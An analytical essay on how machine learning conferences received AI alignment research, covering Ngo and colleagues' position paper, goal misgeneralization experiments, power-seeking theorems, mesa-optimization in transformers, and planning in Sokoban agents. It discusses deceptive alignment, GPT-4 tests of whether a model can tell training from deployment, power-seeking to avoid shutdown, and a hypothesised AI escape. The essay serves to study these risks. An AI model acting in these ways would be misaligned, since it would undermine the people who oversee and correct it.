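ICML rejected the paper in 2023. Ngo described the decision on Twitter, and his words are preserved in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a Reddit forum for mocking the online community around LessWrong. According to Ngo, the conference told him that it allowed position papers, but that this paper's key concerns were too "speculative", which made it "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

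The quotation is plausible, even though the source is hostile to Ngo and he was reporting a decision he disagreed with. "Objectively established" echoes the conference's call for papers, which the thread also quotes. The call offered potential impact as an alternative standard, so the rules did not require the rejection. The decision also seems somewhat inconsistent with ICML's advice to meta-reviewers a year earlier that a position piece needs no experiments. According to one sympathetic but secondhand account, the reviewers liked the paper and a chair overruled them. If so, the rejection reflects one person's view of what ICML should publish more than the taste of reviewers in general.

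ICLR accepted a revised text for its 2024 conference. Between the two decisions, the authors had changed both the evidence and the presentation.

The new evidence is two tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Neither could have been in the original ICML submission, because the deadline was in January 2023 and GPT-4 came out in March. An interim version of the preprint, from after the deadline, already reports the result of one test and mentions the other.

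In the first test, Ngo and colleagues gave GPT-4 two-choice questions that researchers at Anthropic had written to probe what a language model knows about itself. The model received no worked examples. One question was whether human feedback changes its weights. Another was whether Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, or Frank Sinatra was more relevant to its development. GPT-4 answered 85% correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Earlier tests of this kind had been inconclusive. Some of the questions are easy for anyone who knows roughly what a language model is, so a high score shows that GPT-4 had such knowledge and could apply it to itself when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted.

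In the second test, GPT-4 read ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and some from 2023, and had to say whether each could have been part of its training data. It got all ten right, which random guessing would do with a probability of 1 in 1,024. It explained that its data ended in September 2021 and compared the dates. With all dates removed, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers, and otherwise relied on clues such as who held a certain job at the time. The paper takes this as a sign that models could learn to tell training from deployment, which deceptive alignment requires. It acknowledges that the cutoff date may have been in GPT-4's hidden instructions.

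Both experiments are small and test one part of the argument. Neither tests whether GPT-4 had its own goal, let alone a misaligned one. If ICML really wanted technical work that established the key concerns, these experiments would hardly have been enough.

The changes in presentation may have mattered as much.

| | Interim preprint | ICLR text |
|---|---|---|
| End of the abstract | Misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world" | Such systems would be difficult to align and may appear aligned when they are not |
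| Definition of an internally represented goal | One sentence, illustrated with a planning agent called PlaNet | Three explicit conditions |
| Research directions | A section of the main text | An appendix |
| Type of paper | Called a position paper in the introduction | Called a position paper in the abstract as well |

The sentence about human control had attracted ridicule. The Reddit thread's author cites a tweet suggesting that this sentence had not improved the paper's chances at ICML. The ICLR version moves the scenarios of AGIs taking over to an appendix, where personal assistants gradually acquire influence over large companies or an AGI designs new weapons. The main text still calls deploying power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk.

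They also added a note for readers of the reviewed manuscript, saying that the paper mainly contributes conceptual analysis of existing findings, "as is typical for ICLR position papers", rather than new empirical or theoretical results. This reads like an answer to ICML's objection, or to the same objection from an ICLR reviewer. They argue that reasoning about things nobody has yet cleanly observed is justified because networks are hard to inspect, new abilities can appear with little warning, and progress is fast. Hubinger had defended the 2019 report in much the same way.

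After the acceptance, Ngo wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a major machine learning conference had accepted a high-level case for misalignment as an existential risk. He added that the ICML paper by Langosco and colleagues had made such a case "a little bit", which is a fair description, since that paper has one passage on human disempowerment in its introduction. So Ngo did not regard that paper's acceptance in 2022 as a sign that conferences had accepted the larger argument.

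### The second paper on goal misgeneralization

If experiments made the difference, another experimental paper on the same failure should also have done well. Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind posted one in October 2022, three months after the ICML conference. Its subtitle, *Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, states its thesis. The games described earlier, from the website they built for the paper, are only some of its examples.

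They define goal misgeneralization without the agent and device mixtures. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little further tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, is enough to make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, three things hold:

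- The model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition handles a case that was a problem for the definition in the ICML paper. A CoinRun agent that could not recognize a coin away from a wall would need a lot of training to go after one, so it would lack the capability, and its failure would not count as goal misgeneralization. An observer can in principle check this by training the agent a little more and watching how quickly it improves. What counts as "a little" is a matter of judgment, and so is the list of other goals, because almost any behavior does well at some task.

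Their definition applies to language models as easily as to game agents. In one example, they prompted DeepMind's language model Gopher to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. With none, it still asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking a question before answering, which fit all ten examples.

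Another agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the experimenters substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though its observations included the negative reward it was receiving. A third agent, which learned continuously with no separate test phase, was rewarded for chopping trees. It became good at chopping before it had experienced scarcity, and cut down the whole forest, which could then regrow only slowly.

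Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, which competently explained how to commit crimes when asked, against its developers' intentions. They suggest that it had learned to be informative, when the intended goal was to be helpful without doing harm. Ngo and colleagues are right to call this example speculative, since human raters may have rewarded harmful answers during training. In that case, the reward was wrong and the model had learned what it was trained to do.

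The preprint was marked as under review, but no conference version is known. It covered several kinds of system, while the ICML paper used one suite of games, and it ended with imagined catastrophes involving more advanced AI. Reviewers may have objected to these scenarios, or to examples that show a failure without measuring how often it occurs. They may also have found the work less novel because ICML had just published a paper on the same phenomenon. Or its authors may have stopped submitting it because other researchers were already citing the preprint. None of these explanations has direct support, and the case is only weak evidence against the idea that experiments guaranteed acceptance.

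### Theorems about power

NeurIPS accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in 2021. The paper addresses the last step of the argument by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power. Philosophers had argued for this claim informally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that even a robot with a goal as modest as fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

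To turn this into mathematics, they needed a definition of power. They call a state powerful if an agent starting there could do well by many different reward functions. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions R, let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future, and let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest total discounted reward obtainable from state s. The power of s is

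POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot affect what it earns for being there. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single-step reward.

In a small invented example, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a state where somebody switches it off for good. The right path leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. For the switched-off state, the formula reduces to the average of one such number, which is 1/2. In the hall, the agent can pick the best of the three rooms, so the hall is more powerful, with a value of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

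If the agent is patient enough that only its final state matters, it goes right whenever the best of the four final states is one of the rooms, which happens three times out of four. This depends little on the rewards being evenly distributed. If four different numbers are assigned so that being switched off gets the highest, swapping that number with any one room's number makes going right best, and there are three such swaps. Turner and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to prove more generally that when one choice leaves more options open than another, in a sense they define precisely, most ways of rearranging the rewards favor the choice with more options.

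A reviewer could check the proofs without having an opinion on whether AI might escape human control. But the theorems are far from establishing that it might. They describe optimal policies, while trained networks are usually far from optimal. They also count every rearrangement of a reward function as equally relevant, though training makes some goals more likely than others. Ngo and colleagues note that later work extended the results to a class of suboptimal policies and to agents that learn internally represented goals. Still, even if most goals would make an agent avoid being switched off, that does not show that a particular training method produces one of them.

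Like Langosco and colleagues, Turner and colleagues isolated one step of a long argument, supported it with something reviewers knew how to assess, and left the rest as motivation. But power-seeking is a different step from learning the wrong goal, so the NeurIPS decision is weak evidence of how reviewers would have received mesa-optimization.

### Separate tracks for position papers

The ICML rejection came shortly before conferences began to treat position papers as a separate category. By its July 2024 conference, ICML was publishing papers whose titles began with "Position". One, about protecting privacy when models train on large public datasets, won a best paper award. The same program included a proposal that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their systems for safety problems in the public interest.

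ICML's 2025 proceedings had a separate track for position papers. The listing in dblp, a computer science bibliography, *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), includes *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* among the oral presentations. Another is about what regulators of generative AI could learn from social media. The track also accepted a paper closer to the catastrophic worry, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no system has learned the wrong goal. David Krueger, who had joined the goal misgeneralization project after its preprint, co-wrote the paper. He also used the format outside safety, co-writing a position paper on causal inference that ICML accepted the same year.

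NeurIPS also had such a track by 2026. It required authors to write their papers substantially by themselves and to use AI only for tasks like copy-editing, according to Backlist's *NeurIPS position paper track cracks down on AI-generated submissions* (2026).

A separate track for position papers changes what reviewers judge. ICML's 2026 instructions tell them not to comment on whether they agree with a position. That would make "too speculative" harder to defend as an objection, though reviewers could still find an argument weak. Hubinger and colleagues had no such track in 2019. They could have sent their report to the main track, where it would have competed with papers reporting new methods and measurements.

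### Inferences from five papers

| Paper | Main support | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Argument and a small mathematical model | No known submission |
| Turner and colleagues | Theorems | Accepted at NeurIPS 2021 |
| Langosco and colleagues | Experiments with game agents | Accepted at ICML 2022 |
| Shah and colleagues | Examples from several kinds of system | Preprint, no known conference version |
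| Ngo and colleagues | Argument based largely on other people's findings | Rejected at ICML 2023, accepted at ICLR 2024 |

The most informative comparison is between two ICML decisions. In 2022, the conference accepted a paper with experiments on misaligned goals, and in 2023 it rejected one that argued about such goals at length. ICML rejects most submissions, so the rejection alone needs little explanation, but Ngo reported that the reason was a lack of established technical work, not the topic. This favors the view that experiments helped Langosco and colleagues.

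But the two papers also differed in how much they claimed. Langosco and colleagues needed to convince reviewers that an agent ran past a coin, while Ngo and colleagues wanted them to take seriously a threat to human control from systems that did not exist. The size of these claims may have affected how the papers fared, as well as whether they included experiments.

The ICLR decision rules out the strongest form of the explanation, that a major conference would not accept a case for misaligned goals without experiments that demonstrate them. It does not show why the outcome changed, since the conference, reviewers, text and year were all different. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by the time ICLR decided, its reviewers had spent a year with systems that made AGI seem less remote. An argument's reception in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how it would have been received in 2019.

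Rejected papers are also much harder to find than accepted ones. Ngo's is known because he complained about it in public. The most useful addition would be a paper with sound experiments on misaligned goals that ICML or NeurIPS rejected around 2021 or 2022, and its reviews.

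## Mesa-optimization as a topic of accepted machine learning papers

In 2023, ICML published *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, and rejected the position paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues write in their abstract that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and in the introduction they credit the term to the 2019 report by Hubinger and colleagues. Von Oswald's CV lists the paper as an oral presentation. The conference was clearly willing to publish the term, which suggests that reviewers did not object to the word itself, although they may have read a somewhat different abstract.

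### In-context learning as gradient descent

A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, which can be pieces of words or, in these experiments, lists of numbers. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. If the input contains a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, a language model will often supply the missing translation. This is called in-context learning, which means that the network gets better at a task because of examples in its input, while its weights stay the same. The learning must therefore happen during the forward pass, the computation that turns the input into the output.

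Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that this computation can itself be gradient descent, the method that trained the network in the first place. A small example shows how. Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x. The input contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the value of y at x = 3. A conventional program would fit a model y = Wx by reducing the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

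where N is the number of examples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

If W starts at 0 and η = 0.2, W increases by 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1. The model now predicts 1 × 3 = 3, halfway from its initial answer of 0 to the correct answer of 6.

An attention layer can arrive at the same number without ever writing down W. It computes a key and a value for each example, and a query for the token that needs an answer. It multiplies each value by the product of key and query, then adds up the results. (Standard attention first passes these products through a function called softmax. The simplified version here, linear attention, leaves that out.) Let the key be xᵢ, the value 0.1·yᵢ and the query 3. The layer's output is then

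0.2 × (1·3) + 0.4 × (2·3) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3

The two procedures give the same output for any examples, because both compute (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ·xᵢ·x, where x is the query. If the examples follow the rule y = −x, the same layer outputs −1.5, which is again halfway to the correct answer. The layer's weights determine what it uses as keys and values, and the slope comes entirely from the input.

Each additional layer can take another step. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer also subtracts the current predictions from the examples' y values, so the next layer works on the remaining error. In the example, the y values shrink from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second layer adds 0.1 × (1·3 + 2·6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

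To test whether training would find such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks with ten examples of ten numbers each. They drew a new rule for every task, so the layer could not succeed by memorizing one. Its predictions matched those of a gradient step almost perfectly. The researchers also averaged the trained weights with their hand-constructed ones, and the average performed just as well. This is good evidence that the two sets of weights implement the same method, since averaging the weights of two unrelated methods would usually produce a layer that implements neither.

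*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) explains the match by proving that, for one layer of linear attention on data of this kind, the weights that carry out one gradient step achieve the lowest possible training loss.

### From labeled examples to sequences

These experiments gave the network inputs already paired with their answers and scored only its final prediction. Language models instead learn by predicting each token of a long sequence from the ones before it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues asked in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023) whether that kind of training also produces an inner optimizer.

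They generated sequences in which each element is a fixed matrix W* times the previous element, plus some noise. W* was different for every sequence, so the network had to work it out from the elements it had already seen. The researchers' hypothesis was that it would do so by reducing the inner objective

L_t(W) = Σᵢ ½‖sᵢ₊₁ − W·sᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs of neighboring elements seen by time t.

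The evidence is strongest for the simplest networks. With one layer of linear attention and tokens that already contained neighboring elements, the trained weights closely matched the pattern for a gradient step. For deeper linear networks, the researchers found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head that reproduced what the trained network did with 3,200. The formula was hard to interpret as an optimization method, so they turned to probes, which are simple models used to estimate a given quantity from a network's internal activity.

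In full transformers, which received the raw sequence, the first layer copied each element next to the one that followed it, so the network built its own training pairs. Probes recovered the next element more and more accurately in later layers. That alone would be weak evidence, since almost any method of prediction gets closer to the answer as it proceeds. A second probe tested more specifically for a transformed version of the input that would let one gradient step solve the whole regression, as the theory of von Oswald and colleagues had predicted. This probe also became more accurate with depth.

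Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a "mesa-layer", which solves the regression exactly instead of taking a single step. Small language models predicted text better with this layer than with linear attention. The researchers acknowledged that this did not establish that mesa-optimization occurs in standard transformers.

The second paper, which has "mesa-optimization" in its title, did less well at conferences than the first. Von Oswald and colleagues presented it as an oral at an ICLR 2024 workshop on understanding foundation models, but the first author's CV lists it only as a preprint. There is no known record of a submission to a main conference or of any reviews. In an October 2024 revision, they dropped the term from the abstract but kept it in the title and text. They might have wanted the abstract to be clear to readers who didn't know the term. If they had thought the term was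 hurting the paper's chances, they would presumably have changed the title first.

Researchers have since used the prefix "mesa-" to name a type of network layer. *MesaNet*, by von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, presents a version of this mesa-layer that can process the parts of a sequence in parallel, which makes it practical for larger models. ICLR published the paper in 2026.

### When training reaches the inner optimizer

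Even when the best weights are known, training may not reach them. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that training does reach them under one condition. NeurIPS accepted the paper for the main track of its 2024 conference, where Zheng presented it as a poster.

Their sequences follow x_{t+1} = W·x_t without noise. W is a diagonal matrix whose entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own constant speed and never grows or shrinks. The network is one layer of linear attention. Its weights start in a simple diagonal pattern, and training follows gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

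The condition applies to products of up to four coordinates of the sequence's first element, each raised to some power. If any coordinate in a product appears only to the first power, the product's expected value must be zero. Certain higher-order moments must also be finite. Coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero satisfy the condition. It prevents training from pushing the off-diagonal weights away from zero, and training then converges to a layer that takes one gradient step, starting from W = 0, on the regression problem defined by the sequence so far.

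Zheng and colleagues also worked out how large the step is. For long training sequences it depends on the ratio

c = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶]

where x is the starting value of a coordinate. Late in a long sequence, the layer's prediction for that coordinate is about c·x² times the correct value. For a normal distribution with variance σ², E[x⁴] is 3σ⁴ and E[x⁶] is 15σ⁶, so c is 1/(5σ²). Since x² averages σ², the layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, however much of the sequence it has seen.

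This happens because the layer has to use the same step size for every sequence. A step five times as large would be right on average, but it would badly overshoot when x was large, and the squared error penalizes those cases most. If every sequence instead starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, one step size works for all of them, and Zheng and colleagues proved that the layer then predicts correctly. So a trained model can contain an inner optimizer that does its task badly. They expected deeper networks, which can take several steps, to do better.

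Zheng and colleagues considered a case that violates the condition, in which every sequence starts with a vector of ones. They proved that training then does not lead to plain gradient descent on the regression problem. The off-diagonal weights start to change, and the layer leaves the required pattern. In their simulations, it settled on something like preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales and mixes the directions of the step before taking it. The proof covers only this starting vector, although they present the conclusion as general. It also does not rule out that the trained layer is another kind of optimizer.

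### What the term kept and what it lost

These papers support one step of the 2019 argument rather well. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce a search when the task varies too much for ready-made rules. In the transformer experiments, the rule changed with every sequence, so no stored rule could have worked, and training produced a procedure that fits a new rule to each sequence. The experiments are a small example of ordinary training producing an optimization process inside a network.

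It is less clear whether the procedure meets the 2019 definition, which requires a search for whatever scores high on an explicitly represented objective. The attention layer computes only the update that would reduce the squared error, not the error itself, and changing a single part of the layer could not give it a different objective. For this reason, some forum readers objected to calling it an optimizer. In the example with y = 2x, one could equally say that the layer adds up the y values, weighted by how well each x matches the query. The objection is weaker for deep networks, which improve an answer over many layers, but even there the objective exists only in the researchers' description.

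A larger difference, which forum readers also pointed out, is that these inner optimizers fit data and do not evaluate the consequences of their outputs in the world. The layer reduces the error of an internal model on numbers it has already received. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would not help it do that, so the argument about power-seeking does not apply.

The 2019 report that introduced the term was also concerned with inner objectives that differ from the training objective. Von Oswald and colleagues instead hypothesize that the inner objective is the same as the one used in training, applied to a small model inside the network. They chose not to comment on the risks of mesa-optimization, though they thought their toy model might interest AI safety researchers. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they did not see a direct social impact of their theory, whereas the subject of the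 2019 report had clear social implications.

The term "mesa-optimization" therefore did not keep papers out of ICML in 2023 or NeurIPS in 2024, at least when it referred to something reviewers could check with algebra. Reviewers might have reacted differently in 2019, when the term was new and came with a warning about deceptive AI. Still, ICML 2023 gave an oral presentation to a paper about mesa-optimizers that fit lines to data, and rejected one that avoided the term but argued that AI systems might learn dangerous goals.

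### Planning inside agents that play Sokoban

Transformers that fit lines to data do not take actions. Among trained agents, the closest match to the 2019 idea comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and playing well requires looking ahead.

The idea that a network could learn to look ahead had reached a main conference by 2019, when ICML published *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban and argued that it behaved as though it planned. Laurent Orseau, a co-author, later ran the gridworld test for the goal misgeneralization paper. The network has three layers with memory, which run three times before each move, and no built-in procedure for simulating the game or searching through moves. Their evidence was that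 it learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. They did not try to find the plan inside the network.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of this design and confirmed the effect of extra time. Showing it the opening position for six more steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent also sometimes paced in circles before pushing anything. Its internal plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the pacing probably gave it time to compute before an irreversible move.

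Still, a network might benefit from extra time for reasons other than planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues, again including David Krueger, looked for direct evidence of planning inside the network. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

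They trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed this information itself. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

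Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns.

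| Layer edited | Agent's own route: learned patterns | Agent's own route: random patterns | Box's route: learned patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between random patterns, but the learned patterns did better on average in every case. Bush and colleagues also checked the network at intervals during training and found that the plans became readable around the time the agent began to benefit from extra time.

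ICLR thus accepted a claim about how a trained agent works internally, a kind of claim that Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 was too hard to verify. Researchers could now change the agent's plan and see its behavior change to match. The abstract presents this as a finding about planning and does not mention mesa-optimization or the danger of wrong goals.

Researchers disagreed about whether the planning counts as search. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which the network has to generate several plans, evaluate their outcomes and choose the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. They had found a plan that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but no sign that the network assigned a value to each alternative.

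In 2025 some of the same researchers studied the network's weights and came to a different conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, store routes. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Erasing what these channels remembered from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the sizes of the groups.

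The weights between these channels extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another can replace it. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

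On this basis they concluded that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. They contrasted their agent with transformers that fit regressions, which they did not consider agents. Their agent seems closer to the 2019 definition, since it builds alternative routes, lets them compete and acts on the winner. But a route's only score is the strength of its activation, and whether that counts as the explicitly represented objective the definition requires is a matter of interpretation. The paper has no known conference version, so there is no decision to show whether reviewers would accept the conclusion as worded.

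If activation strength is the objective, it differs from the reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so a longer route should have a lower value. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the activations for that route connect the box to the target sooner and then suppress those for the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They call the mismatch benign because the agent still pushes the boxes onto the targets. The Sokoban agent therefore has something like an inner search with nearly the right goal, whereas the CoinRun agent had the wrong goal and nobody had shown that it searched.

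## What authors, forum readers and machine learning researchers say

When the team behind the CoinRun experiment presented it online in June 2021, they chose not to call the result inner misalignment. Many alignment researchers associated that term with mesa-optimization, and the team did not want anyone to think they had demonstrated it. They also named the audience they hoped to reach. As jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, put it, the examples should help convince the broader machine learning community, "especially those who study OOD robustness", that such failures exist. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, and jbkjr is evidently Jack Koch.)

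They wrote this seven months before ICML's submission deadline, so it was a plan rather than an explanation they came up with after the paper succeeded. It is good evidence that they were deliberately addressing robustness researchers, but it doesn't show why the reviewers agreed.

### The forum discussion of June 2021

The post drew five comments. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, liked the videos most and suggested clips of five to ten seconds showing the CoinRun agent in training and then in the test. He thought the CoastRunners clip had succeeded largely because it was funny and easy to share. His advice was about spreading a result, but such clips could also help persuade reviewers, because a viewer can see within seconds that the agent is competent and isn't going for the coin.

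Rohin Shah, who later led the second paper on goal misgeneralization, posted the summary he planned to publish in the Alignment Newsletter. He was glad that "these experiments have finally been run" and found it particularly clear in CoinRun that the capabilities were robust and the objective was not.

Jacob Hilton, a co-author of Procgen, had no doubt that the agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". He was more cautious about the team's attempt to find out what the network responds to. The team had used tools from an earlier study of a CoinRun agent to pick out features (patterns of activity inside the network) and illustrated each with the game images that activate it most. One feature seemed to detect coins in ordinary levels, but no feature did so reliably in levels where the coins had been moved.

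Hilton pointed out that the team had used the modified levels both to choose the most important features and to measure how those features affected the critic's estimate of future reward. A coin feature might exist but have too little effect on those levels to be selected. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their effect on the modified ones. He added that a weaker effect could mean either that the network responds less to a coin in an unusual place, or that it responds as before but gives the coin less weight. Only the second would fit the idea that the agent detects the coin but places no value on it.

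Adam Shimi asked the most questions. He asked why capability failures became more common as the team moved more coins in training. He guessed that a few moved coins teach the agent that running right is not enough, without making it good at anything else. He also questioned the team's explanation that agents prefer "move right" and "go to the corner" because both are simple, since finding the corner of a maze seemed to him much more complex than moving right. He wondered whether a proxy is easier to correct when it is nearly as complex as the intended goal, but noted that CoinRun needed very few corrective examples even though the difference in complexity there might be large.

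Koch and Langosco had written that a rigorous definition of a behavioral objective was desirable but beyond the scope of the project. Shimi teased them for discovering that it would be useful to clarify what makes a system goal-directed. So at least one forum reader was asking for a definition before any ICML reviewer could have, which is another possible reason the published paper includes one.

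Evan Hubinger's only comment was a moderator's note that he had added the post to the Alignment Forum from LessWrong. He had proposed the maze experiment and advised the team, so readers can infer little about his opinion of the results from his silence.

The five commenters were a friendly audience, and all but Nanda had an acknowledged part in the work. jbkjr and Langosco thank Shah and Hubinger for guidance and Hilton for help with the tools, and Shimi had commented on a draft of the team's accompanying discussion of terminology. The commenters already took the problem seriously, and they mostly praised the experiments for making the behavior so easy to see.

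### Krueger on academia

David Krueger, who joined the project after the preprint, discussed academia in a podcast interview that appeared six months after the ICML conference. In the published highlights, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023), he describes a mutual "lack of understanding and appreciation" between machine learning researchers and people who work on existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

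Krueger wants to close this gap because he doubts that technical research will be enough. He expects alignment methods to improve but never to reach the standard needed for existential safety. People would then have to agree not to develop or deploy certain systems, and he thinks such an agreement needs wide support in academia and beyond, including from people who are not yet convinced. On this view, winning over academics may matter more than any single technical result.

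The highlights do not mention the goal misgeneralization paper or what reviewers accept. Krueger also does not discuss what alignment researchers might lose by writing for conferences. They might, for example, leave out the parts of an argument that reviewers can't check, as Langosco and colleagues did with inner search.

Some people on LessWrong imagine an AI that communicates with the world through one yes-or-no question a day, yet works out what the world is like from rounding errors in its own hardware and plans an escape. Krueger doubts this, but since thought experiments cannot settle the disagreement, he would test how much a system can infer about its surroundings from very limited data. In the game experiments, researchers took the same approach to the worry about learned goals. They replaced a story about advanced AI with a question about a system they could train.

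Krueger's own interests cover both ways of describing the problem. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile in his own words, he asks whether large models trained on broad data will develop a form of agency through mesa-optimization. He also asks whether they will suffer from spurious dependencies and causal confusion (mistaking something that accompanies an outcome for its cause). Elsewhere he lists out-of-distribution generalization and invariant prediction. His part in a paper about robustness therefore does not suggest that he had dismissed mesa-optimization.

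He also has strong reasons to want machine learning researchers on his side. He writes in the profile that he went into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, and existential risk in particular. According to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he came to consider human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. His account of the gap may still be accurate, but he formed it by trying to close that gap, and he gave the interview after the paper had succeeded.

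### Whether the result was new or relevant

Those who welcomed the experiments thought the field had lacked evidence. Shah wrote that it now had "actual empirical examples of the phenomenon". Shimi told the team "you showed experiments are at least possible". Both already believed that a system could learn the wrong goal, so only the demonstration was new to them.

Robustness researchers already had plenty of demonstrations of systems failing under distribution shift, and might have asked what the term "goal misgeneralization" added. Slides from STAI Summer School's *AI Safety and AI Alignment* (2023) put goal misgeneralization under robustness, along with shortcuts, and put reward hacking under specification, the problem of defining a system's purpose. The slides classify the failure and do not criticize the experiments, but anyone who groups goal misgeneralization with shortcuts, such as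 recognizing cows by the grass around them, could reasonably regard it as a special case of a familiar problem.

One forum reader put the objection more precisely in response to the team's discussion of terminology, writing that "every robustness failure can be interpreted as an objective robustness failure". The reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective.

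The team had already conceded much of this. The distinction between capability failures and objective failures disappears if an agent's behavioral objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning, with no allowance for mistakes, would infer from everything the agent does. That objective only redescribes the agent's behavior, so the agent always does well by it and never has a capability failure. An agent that falls into every pit simply has the objective of falling into pits. If the researchers instead judge competence by the intended reward, that agent is incompetent, but its behavioral objective also differs from the intended one, so every capability failure is also an objective failure.

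The team therefore proposed a spectrum, from agents that become inept to agents that stay competent but do the wrong thing. They accepted that one could say the CoinRun agent had failed to learn the capability of pursuing coins, but found it more natural to say that it had learned to get through levels and used that skill to reach the end.

The objection rules out a sharp boundary, but a spectrum can still be useful. An agent that falls into the first pit and one that clears every pit but goes to the wrong place both fail out of distribution, but better jumping would help only the first. The agent and device mixtures in the ICML paper were a later attempt to express this intuitive difference as a formula.

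One could object that the experiments left out the dangerous part. Hubinger worried about what he called on AXRP "the actual objective that your model learns to try to follow internally", and nobody had found such an objective in the game agents.

The agents in these experiments did not deceive anyone, either. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, from August 2022, Hubinger separates deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. His example of the latter is a language model trained on many examples of people making a certain programming mistake, which it reproduces even though in some sense it knows the correct code. The CoinRun agent is even further from deceptive alignment, since it had no way to represent its own training.

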